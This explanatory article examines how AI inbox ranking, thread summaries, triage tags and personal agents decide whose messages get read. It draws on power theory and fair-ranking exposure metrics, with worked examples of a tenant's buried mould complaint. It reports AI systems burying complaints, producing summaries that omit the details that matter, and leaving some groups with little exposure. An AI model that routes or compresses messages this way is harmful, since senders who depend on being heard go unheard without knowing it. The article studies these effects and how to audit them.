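# Attention routing: how AI ranking, summaries and triage decide who is heard, and how that can be audited

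## What attention routing is and where AI does it

Attention routing means deciding, by ranking, summarising or sorting, which people and items reach a reader who cannot look at everything. Secretaries, newspaper editors and hospital receptionists have long done it. Software took over much of the work with spam filters and social media feeds, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do a growing part of it in email, recruitment and government. Most people who study the subject use other names for it. Computer scientists call parts of it "fair ranking" or "fairness in summarisation". Media scholars write about "gatekeeping", and content moderation specialists about "demotion", "visibility reduction" or "shadowbanning".

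Suppose a tenant emails a housing office about black mould in a child's bedroom. The office gets more mail than its staff can read, so an AI assistant orders the inbox, writes a morning digest and tags every message by urgency. It puts the tenant's email in thirty-fourth place, too low to appear on the first screen. In the digest, it shortens the email's four paragraphs, which mention the child's cough and two earlier letters, to "Tenant reports condensation in flat". It tags the email "not urgent". The housing officer works down the first screen, skims the digest and turns to her appointments. By the next morning, newer messages have pushed the complaint further down, and nobody has read it or decided to refuse it.

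### Where a person drops out

The tenant in this case is the sender, the person whose message, application, post or testimony the system routes. The officer is the reader, the person whose attention the system allocates. A reader can also be an institution, such as a ministry that invites comments on a draft law, even though only a few officials will look at the comments.

Ranking software gives each item a score, usually a prediction of how likely the reader is to open it, answer it or find it important, and lists the items from highest score to lowest. This removes nothing from the list, but the reader won't see messages below the point where they stop scrolling. If an officer handling complaints stops after twenty-five messages, the twenty-fifth might get a reply with a score of 0.61 while the twenty-sixth, at 0.60, goes unread. If the software also learns from what the reader opens, it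 can rank later complaints even lower, because each unopened complaint counts as evidence that the reader doesn't open complaints.

At this stage, the tenant lost exposure, which is the attention an item is likely to receive given where the system has placed it. If nine in ten officers look at the top line of the list and one in ten gets as far as the tenant's email on line 34, the top line has an exposure of 0.9 and the tenant's line has an exposure of 0.1, whatever the two emails contain.

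A summarising model turns many messages into a few sentences, so it has to drop most of what people wrote. It leaves out some senders entirely, and for others it omits the detail that would have made a reader act, such as the mould, the cough and the two earlier letters. "Tenant reports condensation in flat" is not false, so it would pass a check for factual errors. Its fault is poor coverage, where coverage means how much of what a given person said appears in the summary.

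Triage sorts items into classes that get different treatment, and people go unheard when their messages are left waiting in a low-priority class. If an office can answer fifty messages a day, receives fifty urgent ones a day and always answers those first, it never reaches the messages tagged "not urgent". Designers of computer schedulers call this starvation. In a slack week, the same tag would delay the same email by only an afternoon, so the tag alone doesn't show how much harm it did.

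In practice, these operations affect one another. A digest may draw only on the highest-ranked messages, and an urgency tag may feed into the score. The digest also makes the officer less likely to find a low-ranked message herself, since she has little reason to scroll if she believes she has caught up. An unsorted inbox isn't fair either. Without the assistant, she would have read the first fifty messages to arrive, and other tenants' messages would have gone unread only because of when they wrote.

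### Why there is nothing to appeal against

When someone refuses an application, removes a post or bans a user, they act against a particular person on a particular day. The applicant gets a letter, the author finds the post gone, and the user cannot log in. Each knows that something has happened and can ask for a reason, and many can appeal.

The tenant has a copy of the email in the "sent" folder but no reply, and can't tell whether the office is busy, an officer read the email and disagreed, a spam filter caught it, or the assistant ranked it low. If the officer never saw the email, she doesn't know there is anything to look for. The assistant's logs may contain a score and a tag, but neither is a decision about the tenant that a named official made and could reverse.

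Demotion falls between the two situations. It means lowering an item's placement or distribution without removing it, as when a social network has a rule that posts close to the limits of its policy are shown to fewer people. Someone wrote that rule and the system applied it, so a decision was made even if the author of the post never hears of it. The tenant's email, by contrast, ranked low without anyone lowering it. An observer who sees only the final position cannot distinguish a demoted item from one that simply scored badly, which is much of the reason these systems are difficult to audit. An audit here is an organised test of how a system treats the people who depend on it. It can be run by the operator, a regulator, or an outsider with no access to the system's workings.

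### How "shadowban" widened

Long before language models, forum operators hid some users' messages from others and deliberately kept those users unaware of it. In the mid-1980s the bulletin-board software Citadel had a "twit bit", a setting that let a troublesome user keep reading public discussions but hid that user's messages from everyone else. The term "shadow ban" seems to come from moderators at the website Something Awful, who briefly used such a feature in 2001. Michael Pryor of Fog Creek Software, whose project-management program FogBugz also had one, explained in 2006 that people who get no response stop arguing and drift away, and that a spammer who comes back to check will find the spam apparently still in place.

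A dispute in 2018 showed how far the meaning of "shadow banning" had shifted. Vice News reported that Twitter's search box had stopped suggesting the accounts of some Republican supporters in the United States, and alleged shadow banning. Twitter rejected the term because anyone who visited those accounts' pages could still see every tweet. Several newspapers also disputed the story, and the same filter had apparently caught accounts with no obvious politics. The argument was partly about what Twitter had done and partly about vocabulary, since Twitter was using the old definition and its critics a newer one. By 2022 the newer definition was common. It covers any reduction of someone's visibility that nobody tells them about, including delisting, which leaves an account or post out of search results and recommendations, and downranking, which places it lower.

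The wider meaning of "shadowban" fits how platforms now work, but it is harder to test for. A shadowban used to be a setting on one account that staff could look up. Reddit accidentally shadowbanned one user, who spent a year posting comments that nobody else saw before he wrote to the support team and got them back. Downranking comes in degrees and may involve no such setting. A user who suspects it may be right, or may have written something that few people wanted to read.

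### What is in use in late 2026

Gmail is the clearest example in email. When Google announced a set of Gmail features built on its Gemini models on 8 January, the service had more than 3 billion users, according to Munis (2026) in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product that can actually tackle*. Two of these features route attention. One writes a summary at the top of a long thread. The other, AI Inbox, is a separate view of the mailbox that lists suggested to-dos and "topics to catch up on".

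Google's launch post, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, promised that AI Inbox "filters out the clutter" and described how it identifies a user's "VIPs". The signals include whom the user emails frequently, who is in their contacts list and what relationships the model can infer from the content of messages. Google didn't say how these are weighted. The first signal is a problem for the tenant because it counts mail the officer sends, so someone who has written twice without getting a reply still looks like a stranger. The post also says that high-stakes items, such as a bill due tomorrow, should rise to the top, so a complaint that names a date might rank higher than one that describes a cough.

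A lot of sorting happens before AI Inbox picks anything. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, a help page from the product's test phase, the feature draws only on Gmail's "Primary" tab, so an email that Gmail has already filed under "Promotions" cannot appear. It also leaves out messages that the user has archived, muted or snoozed. It does not support attachments, so a photograph of the mould presumably has no effect on what it picks. Nor does it support encrypted mail or delegated inboxes, which let colleagues share access to one account. An office that handles complaints through a delegated account would therefore not have AI Inbox there, though its officers might have it in their own mailboxes. HelenTech's *Gmail の「AI Inbox」機能、米国・英語の Google Workspace ユーザーも利用可能に* (2026), a Japanese trade site's account of the feature as of October, lists the same exclusions.

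According to the help page, each topic has a "Mark all as read" button that also marks the underlying emails as read in the ordinary inbox. An officer can glance at a two-line topic, press the button and mark the tenant's complaint as read without opening it. Anyone who later tries to reconstruct what happened to the message therefore can't take its read status as proof that the officer opened it.

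AI Inbox is still available only to paying users in the United States who write in English. Google first gave it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan, then extended it to cheaper plans at its I/O conference in 2026. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reported that it began to reach Workspace, Google's office software for organisations, in October. Administrators cannot control it, according to *Gmail AI Inbox and Gmail Live Reach Workspace* (Digital Matters, 2026), a guide for charities that relays Google's notice, but individual users can hide it in their settings. The manager of a housing office therefore cannot decide for all staff whether they work from the full list of emails or from AI Inbox's selection.

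Thread summaries have spread much further. Consumer accounts in the United States got them free in January, and on 10 November 2026 Google (2026) began extending them to all Workspace users aged 18 and over, in a gradual rollout of up to fifteen days. They are on by default for people who have Gmail's "smart features" enabled, and either the user or the organisation's administrator can turn them off. Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* instructs users to do this by turning off smart features altogether, which also disables AI-assisted writing and proofreading across Gmail and other Workspace apps. A summary of one thread is a milder intervention than AI Inbox, since the reader has already opened the conversation and the original messages are directly underneath. A participant can still go unheard if the thread has thirty replies and the reader stops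 at the overview.

Search has changed in a similar way. Gmail users with the right subscription or licence can type a question and get an answer that Gemini compiles from several conversations. Google's *search faster and smarter with ai overviews in Gmail search* (2026) includes a sample question asking for the latest comments on a slide deck. An older search would have listed the emails with every commenter's name. Gemini writes a prose answer instead, and if it omits a colleague's comment, the reader can't tell from the answer that anything is missing. Gmail Live, which reached Workspace alongside AI Inbox, does the same by voice, although Digital Matters notes that it shows a card with the source at each turn.

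Google's competitors have similar features. Digital Matters' *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (2026), written for newsletter senders, lists preview summaries and "Priority Messages" in Apple Mail, message summaries in Yahoo Mail, and on-request summaries in Microsoft Outlook.

Personal agents act on what they find as well as sorting it. At the I/O conference Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that runs around the clock, connects to Gmail and other Workspace apps, and is off until the user turns it on. Google designed it to ask before taking high-stakes actions, such as sending an email. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, based on text in the Gmail app, that in October Google was still developing a way to hand AI Inbox tasks to Gemini. There too, the model would wait for the user's approval before sending a message or marking a task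 complete. These checks protect the user from an agent that does too much, but they do little for a sender whose email the agent passes over, because passing over an email doesn't trigger a check.

Social feeds are the older and larger case. Platforms have ranked posts for well over a decade, mostly on behaviour, such as who follows whom, what people click and how long they linger. Some now use language models, or models of the same design, in the ranking. A language model can score the words of a post, so topic and phrasing may affect who sees it before any reader has reacted. Some LinkedIn users have alleged that the site's feed shows women's posts to fewer people. Employers use similar models to sort job applicants, and governments have begun to use them to summarise thousands of responses to public consultations.

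## Why deciding who is heard counts as power

Someone arguably exercised power over the tenant whose email went unread. This isn't obvious, because nobody gave an order or turned down a request, which is what people usually mean by power. The argument starts from the scarcity of attention.

### Attention as a scarce resource

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk in 1971 on how to design organisations for a world with too much information. He compared information to rabbits. When there are many rabbits, lettuce becomes scarce and somebody has to share it out. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In the longer extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon adds that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient.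 He told friends to count their reading time when working out what the New York Times cost them.

Simon concluded from this that a computer or a new department saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. Designers usually start with the information a system will supply, which Simon thought was backwards. In a passage reproduced in *Information and Attention*, he wrote that what matters most is how much information the system can keep away from everyone else in the organisation. An assistant that reduces ninety emails to five lines does well by that standard. But Simon was advising the organisation that receives the mail, and his standard measures only the reader's time, not what the tenant loses.

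*Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) concludes that past a certain volume somebody has to select, and that whoever controls how the selection is done gains influence.

### Grievances that never reach a decision

In the 1950s and 1960s, American political scientists argued about how to find out who held power in a city. In New Haven, Robert Dahl picked contested issues such as urban renewal and school desegregation and recorded whose preferences prevailed. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ruled. Someone using this method would learn nothing about power from the mould complaint, because the office made no decision, so nobody won or lost.

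Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought the method missed half of the subject. Their 1962 article, "Two Faces of Power", described a second "face" of power, which *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) developed and called nondecision-making. A community's dominant values, procedures and existing power relations can keep a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. Their example was a small town that sociologists called Springdale. The school administrators there had grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals.

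Bachrach and Baratz called this the "mobilization of bias", a phrase they borrowed from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. He meant that any form of organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others. A ranked inbox is literally a form of organisation. Unlike the administrators, the tenant did speak up, but a later version of the definition also includes demands "killed before they gain access to the relevant decision-making arena".

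Critics objected that nobody can observe a nondecision, because it is a non-event. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can observe both the grievance and the rules and habits that hold it back, and so can study how they affect it. Their reply works better for an inbox than it did for Springdale, because the tenant's email is dated and the assistant's scores can be examined if the operator keeps them.

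Their definition of power fits less well. In the 1963 article, A has power over B only if the two are in conflict and B gives way for fear of a penalty. They illustrate this with a sentry who shouts "Halt or I'll shoot!" A soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries has not submitted to power. Neither has an intruder who runs on and gets shot, since he never complied. The tenant doesn't comply with anything or fear a penalty, so by this test neither the officer nor the assistant has power over the tenant, and a wider definition is needed to say that they do.

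### Power that nobody chose to use

Lukes (2005), in the second edition of his 1974 book *Power*, says that A exercises power over B when A significantly affects B in a way that is contrary to B's interests, even without a threat. He calls Dahl's approach the one-dimensional view of power and Bachrach and Baratz's the two-dimensional view, and argues for a third dimension. He criticizes Bachrach and Baratz for still looking for decisions. He argues that the bias of a system can persist through group habits and institutional practices, including people's failure to act, without anyone choosing or intending it. He also drops their requirement that researchers find a conflict or grievance. In his view, the most effective power prevents people from having grievances by shaping what they regard as natural or possible.

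The unread email fits the second dimension once we drop, as Lukes does, the requirement that someone made a decision. The third may come later, if a tenant who has written three times without an answer concludes that damp is simply what people in that building put up with, and stops writing. The officer then sees few complaints and takes the block to be dry. Lukes warns against reading this kind of silence as consent. It is also a mistake to assume that everyone who keeps quiet has been silenced, and talk of people's "real interests" can tempt a researcher into it. Lukes accepts that such claims must rest on evidence that could refute them, which a damp meter could provide in this case.

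Some theorists would not call deciding who is heard "power". Talcott Parsons tied power to legitimate authority in pursuit of collective goals, and Hannah Arendt tied it to people acting together. By either definition, an inbox system that buries complaints may be unjust without exercising power. Lukes thinks that every definition of power reflects values and that the disputes will not end. Someone who prefers Arendt's definition could call the tenant's situation domination instead, but would still have to ask whether it was justified.

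Routing can also affect what people say. *Want to be on the top?* (Bucher, 2012) analysed EdgeRank, the algorithm that then ordered Facebook's News Feed. The philosopher Michel Foucault described a prison whose inmates behave because a guard might be watching them at any moment. Bucher argued that Facebook's users instead live with the constant possibility of disappearing, a "threat of invisibility". According to a summary on The Society Pages, a social science site, a post had about a 12 per cent chance of reaching the "Top News" of the user's network. Users who know those odds have a reason to write what the algorithm rewards.

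Users still have some choice in how they respond to algorithms. Cotter (2019), in *Playing the visibility game*, studied influencers on Instagram and concluded that algorithms structure what they do without determining it. But unlike influencers, who know that an algorithm affects their visibility, the tenant doesn't know that the office has an assistant and so can't learn to write for it.

### Measuring who directs attention

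Wojtowicz and his co-authors offer a way to calculate part of the power a ranking system gives each party, which Lukes's definition doesn't quantify. They define attentional agency as the ability to direct attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions, and model three parties. A reader wants to see things she values. An "advocate", such as an advertiser, an influencer or a health ministry, wants her to see particular things. A platform decides the order in which she sees them. Pull measures how well the platform serves the reader, and push measures how well it serves the advocate. On social media, most people are both readers and advocates.

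The value of a ranked list to the reader is

U = δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂ + δ₃u₃ + …

where uₙ is what the item in position n is worth to her and δₙ is the weight of that position, meaning how much attention it gets. The first position has a weight of 1, and no later position weighs more than the one before it. The value to the advocate, V, uses the same weights with the advocate's own values. The platform picks the order with the highest expected λU + (1 − λ)V, given what it knows about the reader. The number λ runs from 0, where only the advocate counts, to 1, where only the reader does. Then

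Pull = U(λ) / U(1) and Push = V(λ) / V(0)

so each party's score is what it gets, divided by what it would get if the platform served it alone.

Suppose the officer's inbox holds a note from her manager, worth 8 to her, the tenant's complaint, worth 5, and an advertisement for accounting software, worth 1. The advertiser values its own message at 6 and the others at 0. The three positions have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

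| Order of messages | U | V | Pull | Push | Platform picks it when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, tenant, advertisement | 10.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.10 | above 0.60 |
| Manager, advertisement, tenant | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.85 | 0.50 | between 0.46 and 0.60 |
| Advertisement, manager, tenant | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.52 | 1.00 | below 0.46 |

A platform that weighs the two sides equally, with λ at 0.5, chooses the middle row. The officer gives up 15 per cent of the value available to her. The tenant's message loses four-fifths of its attention, dropping from a weight of 0.5 to 0.1, but neither score includes this loss because the tenant is neither the reader nor the advertiser. Measuring it requires treating the tenant as an advocate too. The platform could do most for the tenant by putting the complaint first, so the tenant's push is 0.5 in the first row and 0.1 in the other two.

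Pull also depends on the platform's estimate of what the reader wants. If the assistant wrongly estimates the complaint's value to the officer at 0.5, it will list the complaint last even with λ at 1, and Pull will still be a perfect 1. The platform bases its estimate on readers' behaviour, which, as Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge, can diverge sharply from what is good for people.

The trade-off disappears if reader and advocate want the same order, or if each is indifferent to what the other cares about, because both scores can then reach 1. Better AI gives the platform a more accurate picture of the reader, which helps it find what she wants and also helps advertisers target her. It also lets the platform select smaller pieces of text. An older search engine ranked whole web pages, while a language model can take a sentence from each of several pages and omit the rest. Wojtowicz and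 his co-authors are mainly interested in omitted advertisements, but a model can also omit the tenant's cough and earlier letters. For a block of AI-written text, they suggest a weight of 1 for whatever is in it and 0 for everything else. By that rule, a sender whom a digest omits gets no attention.

They propose that platforms publish Pull and Push scores for different groups of users, sell a version without push, and offer a neutral order such as newest first. Publishing the scores would expose a platform that served some groups of readers worse than others, but it would help senders only if the platform counted them as advocates.

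### Whose agent does the reading

An AI agent that searches and reads on someone's behalf takes over more of the choice than a ranked list does. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that the big platform companies will gain more control over attention if they control these agents. They distinguish intermediaries by whether they represent one side, like a lawyer, or go between two, like a matchmaker; whether they serve their clients or themselves; and whether they merely pass things on or determine what the two sides can do. In their view, today's platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and determine what both sides can do.

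A person who uses several sites and apps today forms her own picture of the world and sees things that no single company chose for her. An agent that browses for her decides what she sees and how it is presented, so it can influence her view of everything through emphasis or a hint of disapproval. She stops checking for herself because she has handed that task to the agent. She will also find it hard to leave, because an agent that has spent years learning her habits serves her better than a new one would. Kapoor and his co-authors expect this outcome by default, because the platform companies already have the users and have billions in AI investment to recoup. They base this forecast on incentives and don't measure what any existing agent hides.

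Their alternative is the "agent advocate", which would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud and act only for her. It could merge her feeds from several social networks into one. They want governments to support this with public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking outside agents.

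Kapoor and colleagues address several objections. People may prefer the platforms' agents because they are convenient. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, a company that starts out serving users may stop doing so, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. They answer that even a partial move towards advocates would help, and that agents, unlike earlier tools, can work across platforms that are closed off from each other. A further objection is that agents might never become reliable enough for wide use, but this is much weaker now that agents such as Google's Gemini Spark have arrived.

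All this would do more for the officer than for the tenant. A loyal agent would follow the officer's wishes, and she may wish to see fewer complaints. Kapoor and his co-authors envisage a representative on each side. That suits a buyer and a seller who can both walk away, but the tenant can't easily change landlords. The tenant's agent could write a better email and send it again every morning, but so could every other tenant's, and the officer would soon have more emails than she could read.

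### Objections to calling it power

One reply, drawn from Simon's own argument, is that every filter leaves something out. An officer who can read only fifty of ninety messages will miss forty whatever software she uses, so going unread can't be a wrong in itself. But arrival order, a random draw and a score for likely interest would each leave out different people, so whoever picks the method is deciding something that matters to all ninety senders. A critic of the assistant should therefore compare it with another method the office could use.

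Human gatekeepers such as secretaries and editors often did this work badly too. Bachrach and Baratz and Lukes do not exempt them, and the leaders of Springdale exercised this power without software, so the objection shows only that this kind of power is old. One difference is scale. A secretary's dislikes affect a single office, and a writer whom one editor turns down can try the next, but if a thousand offices use the same model, they can all overlook the same kind of letter, and no single reader can see the pattern. Another difference is that a caller can argue with a secretary. Software is easier to test, however, because a researcher can send a model ten thousand test letters, while a secretary would notice them.

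Readers also have a right to ignore people. Freedom of speech doesn't include a right to an audience, and Simon supported people protecting their attention. This objection largely succeeds for private mail, where it would be hard to justify limiting that right. But the right belongs to the reader, so a platform can't use it to defend a ranking that she didn't choose and wouldn't want. Some readers have also taken on a duty to listen. A ministry that invites comments on a draft law, or a landlord who asks tenants to report repairs by email, has less freedom to ignore messages than someone deleting a newsletter.

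Spam and abuse filters are a harder case, because they often protect the people with the least power. Without them, attention would go to whoever could send the most, and someone receiving hundreds of threats would have to read through them to find a message from a friend. *Push and Pull* treats a safety filter as a form of push, with the public's interest in safety as the advocate. On this view, a filter can protect people and still be an exercise of power, which somebody should be able to justify. That is difficult because explaining how the filter works helps spammers get round it, while keeping it secret leaves innocent people who are blocked with no idea what happened. A spam folder that the reader can open partly solves this, as do staff who review a block when the sender asks.

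Lukes argues that people can exercise power without intending to, and Bachrach and Baratz had already said of dominant groups that "simply supporting the established political process" tends to protect their position. This applies to the assistant's designers, who wanted to help busy staff, and to the office, which wanted to answer its mail, though both may have meant no harm. But not every misfortune counts as power. If a storm cuts off the office's internet connection, the tenant goes unheard and nobody has exercised power. With the assistant, the vendor or the office could have set things up differently. Their good intentions affect how much anyone should blame them, but they can no longer call the result an accident once they learn that complaints about damp are being ranked low and leave the settings as they are.

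### When filtering becomes objectionable

If all filtering involves some power, then calling it power doesn't show that it is wrong. A friend who skims a long email, for example, has done nothing wrong. Four conditions help identify the filtering that needs justifying: it operates at large scale, people depend on it, it is hidden, and there is no way to contest the result.

Scale depends on more than the number of users. Bachrach and Baratz distinguished the domain of power (how many people it affects) from its scope (the range of things it affects) and its weight (how deeply it affects them). Gmail's sorting has an enormous domain, but its weight is trivial for most messages. The housing assistant might affect a few hundred people, and only as tenants, but for one of them a child's health is at stake.

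Dependence on a channel matters because it removes the usual remedy of going elsewhere. Kapoor and his co-authors argue that a go-between has arbitrary power over two parties when they need to reach each other and can do so only through it. A tenant whose message is filtered out has no other landlord to write to, whereas a newsletter writer filtered out of one reader's inbox still has other readers.

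Lukes holds that power is "at its most effective when least observable", and sorting can be hidden from both the sender and the recipient of a message. The housing office hid the sorting from the tenant, and the officer could not tell from the digest how many emails it had left out.

Telling people about the filter is of little use if they can't contest its results. To do that, a sender needs someone with the authority to look again and a way to reach that person. The housing office could easily provide both. Its automatic reply could tell tenants that software sorts their emails and give a phone number for urgent repairs. An officer could also open twenty of the lowest-ranked messages each week, chosen at random, to see who sent them.

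## Measuring exposure in a ranking

If the officer opened some of the lowest-ranked messages each week, she would learn who ends up at the bottom of the list, but not how much attention they lose there or how much a fair order would give them. Computer scientists who study search engines have been developing ways to measure this since the late 2010s. Nearly all of these measures need an estimate of how much attention each place in a list gets. Many also need a score for how much attention each item deserves, which causes most of the problems.

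### How much attention each place gets

In the formula for Pull, each place in the list had a weight. Here the weight of a place is the fraction of readers who look at it, and the usual choice is

w(k) = 1 / log₂(1 + k)

where k is the place, counted from the top. First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. The tenant's email on line 34 would have 0.19, about twice what the housing example assumed. If an item always appears in the same place, its exposure is the weight of that place. If it moves around, its exposure is the average weight of the places it appears in.

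*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) adopts this formula because its weights fall smoothly and it has convenient mathematical properties. The formula doesn't describe any particular inbox. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) uses a curve that assumes a reader at any line goes on to the next with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which fall much more steeply than those of the first formula. The paper also uses a version in which a reader may stop once she finds what she wants, so an item's exposure depends on the quality of the items above it as well as on its own position.

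An operator can measure the real attention curve for its own readers. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, list eye-tracking as a direct method and experiments that swap items as an indirect one. An outsider usually has to borrow a curve from other readers, and it may not fit. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) points out that position matters less when people need to find everything relevant, because they have a reason to look past the first page. This would apply to an officer who must log every complaint. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts, so an email with a red flag on line 20 could get more looks than a plain one on line 10.

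### Six tenants and a small gap in relevance

Suppose six tenants email the housing office about repairs. Three (group A) write in their first language and three (group B) in their second. The assistant sorts the emails by relevance, meaning its estimate of how likely an officer would be to find each one worth acting on.

| Place | Sender | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0.82 | 1.000 |
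| 2 | A2 | 0.81 | 0.631 |
| 3 | A3 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 4 | B1 | 0.79 | 0.431 |
| 5 | B2 | 0.78 | 0.387 |
| 6 | B3 | 0.77 | 0.356 |

Mean relevance is 0.81 in group A and 0.78 in group B, about 4 per cent lower. Mean exposure is 0.710 in group A and 0.391 in group B, 45 per cent lower. With the steeper curve, where half the remaining readers stop at each line, group B gets 87.5 per cent less exposure than group A. If the officer's screen shows only the top three, group B gets no exposure.

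The assistant sorts results the way search engineers long have, by probability of relevance, because that order gives the reader the most value. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, questioned whether this order is still right when the items are people. Their main example is almost the same as the one above, with three men and three women applying for a software job. (They say that the women get 30 per cent less exposure, but the weights they give produce a gap of 45 per cent.) They also mention speakers who want to reach willing listeners, which is closer to the tenants' situation.

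### Equal exposure and proportional exposure

The simplest test that Singh and Joachims define is equal group exposure, also called demographic parity. A ranking passes if both groups have the same mean exposure. The sorted list fails because one group's mean exposure is 0.710 and the other's is 0.391.

No fixed order of these six emails would pass. The group in first place gets more exposure even if its other two emails come last, because the weights of places one, five and six add up to 1.743 and those of places two, three and four to 1.562. The assistant therefore has to vary the order. Suppose the list comes up every morning until someone deals with it, and the assistant flips a coin each time to choose between A-B-A-B-A-B and B-A-B-A-B-A. Both groups then have an average exposure of 0.551. If an email's relevance measures its worth to the officer, the value of the list, U, falls by only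 0.4 per cent. Singh and Joachims report a loss of the same size for their job applicants, from 3.8193 to 3.8031 on a standard scale of ranking quality.

A general method can find mixtures of rankings that meet a fairness condition. The software sets up a grid with a row for each sender and a column for each place. Each cell holds the probability that the sender appears in that place, and each row and column adds up to 1. A sender's exposure is the sum of the probabilities in its row, each multiplied by the weight of the place. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the grid that gives the reader the most value while meeting the fairness condition. The software then breaks the grid down into a few fixed orders, each with its own probability, and draws one to show.

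Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the reader's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order again. This makes the system less confusing to use but harder to audit. A tester with one account would only ever see one order, which would favour some of the people ranked over others. She would need many accounts to find out whether these advantages balance out across readers.

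Equal exposure takes no account of what people wrote. If group B's emails were junk with scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would still put one on roughly every second line. Singh and Joachims therefore offer a second test, in which exposure must be proportional to relevance. They divide each group's mean exposure by its mean relevance and compare the results:

(0.710 / 0.81) ÷ (0.391 / 0.78) = 1.75

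A fair ranking would score 1. To reach that, group A would need an average exposure of 0.561 and group B 0.540. The assistant could achieve this by starting with A on 57 per cent of mornings and with B on the rest. A variant of the test replaces exposure with expected clicks, which are exposure times relevance. The sorted list scores 1.82 on that variant.

Sorting by relevance doesn't always produce a gap like this. When Singh and Joachims applied the proportional test to news articles from two sources, the ordinary ranking was already almost fair.

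Strict proportionality can also be impossible. If one tenant's email scored 1 and the other five scored 0.01, the first tenant would be entitled to 95 per cent of the attention, but the top line of a six-line list gets only 30 per cent. In their 2019 paper, Singh and Joachims therefore loosen the rule. A more deserving item may get less than its proportional share, but not more exposure per unit of merit than a less deserving one.

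### Fairness to each sender

Comparing group averages can hide what happens to individuals. When the assistant alternates between the two orders, A3 and B3 are always in the last two places, even though the group averages are equal.

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply proportionality to individuals, over a series of rankings. The series is fair if each person's total attention, divided by that person's total relevance, comes to the same figure for everyone. They measure unfairness as

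|A₁ − R₁| + |A₂ − R₂| + …

where Aᵢ is the attention that person i has accumulated and Rᵢ is the relevance. To put the two on the same scale, count each as a share of the morning's total. On the first morning, A1 has 30 per cent of the attention and 17 per cent of the relevance. Adding up the gaps for all six tenants gives 0.30. After six mornings in the same order the total is 1.82. If the tenants rotate, so that each spends one morning in every place, it is 0.11.

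Biega and her co-authors designed software that does this without knowing what future lists will contain. Before each ranking, it calculates who has had less attention than they were due and moves them up, as long as the quality of the ranking stays above a minimum the operator sets. If the operator accepts no loss of quality, only people with tied scores can change places.

Diaz and colleagues start from a different principle, equal expected exposure. For any one request, items of the same relevance should get the same exposure on average. No fixed order can do this, because two equally relevant emails cannot share a line. The upper one always has an exposure of 1 and the lower one 0.631. If the assistant swaps them on alternate mornings, each averages 0.815.

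To score a system, Diaz and his co-authors first calculate each item's target, which is the exposure it would get if the system chose at random among all the orders that put more relevant items above less relevant ones. They then square the difference between each item's actual exposure and its target, and add up the squares. If an auditor regards the six emails as equally relevant, the target for each is 0.551. The sorted list scores 0.29, and a complete shuffle scores 0, the best possible score.

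But if the auditor treats 0.82 and 0.81 as different grades of relevance, only one order puts the more relevant emails first. The sorted list then matches its target and also scores 0. The same list can therefore be rated quite unfair or entirely fair, depending on how finely the auditor grades the emails.

This table shows all the measures for four ways of ordering the list. The expected exposure loss is calculated with all six emails in the same grade. Where the order varies, the figures are long-run averages.

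| Order | Mean exposure, A | Mean exposure, B | Exposure per unit of relevance, A ÷ B | Attention gap per morning | Expected exposure loss | Value to the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by score | 0.710 | 0.391 | 1.75 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 100% |
| Alternating groups, A starts 50% of the time | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 99.6% |
| Alternating groups, A starts 57% of the time | 0.561 | 0.540 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 99.6% |
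| Complete shuffle | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 99.2% |

Alternating the groups removes the gap between them but slightly widens the attention gap between individuals, because B1 now receives more than its share while A3 and B3 stay at the bottom. It also lowers the expected exposure loss. So even with six emails, the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether alternating made the list fairer to individuals.

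The shuffle does well here only because the six scores are so close. In a list that mixed complaints with advertisements, it would push some complaints below the ads. In experiments by Diaz and colleagues, more randomness spread exposure more evenly but gave less of it to relevant items.

All the varying orders rely on repetition to even out exposure. A job applicant whose profile comes up in a thousand searches will get close to the average exposure, whereas a tenant whose email appears in one list, for one officer, gets a single draw. An expected exposure of 0.551 gives that tenant a fair chance of being read, but if the draw goes badly, nobody sees the email and the mould it reports remains. An office would do better to make sure someone reads every urgent message.

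### What comparisons of the measures found

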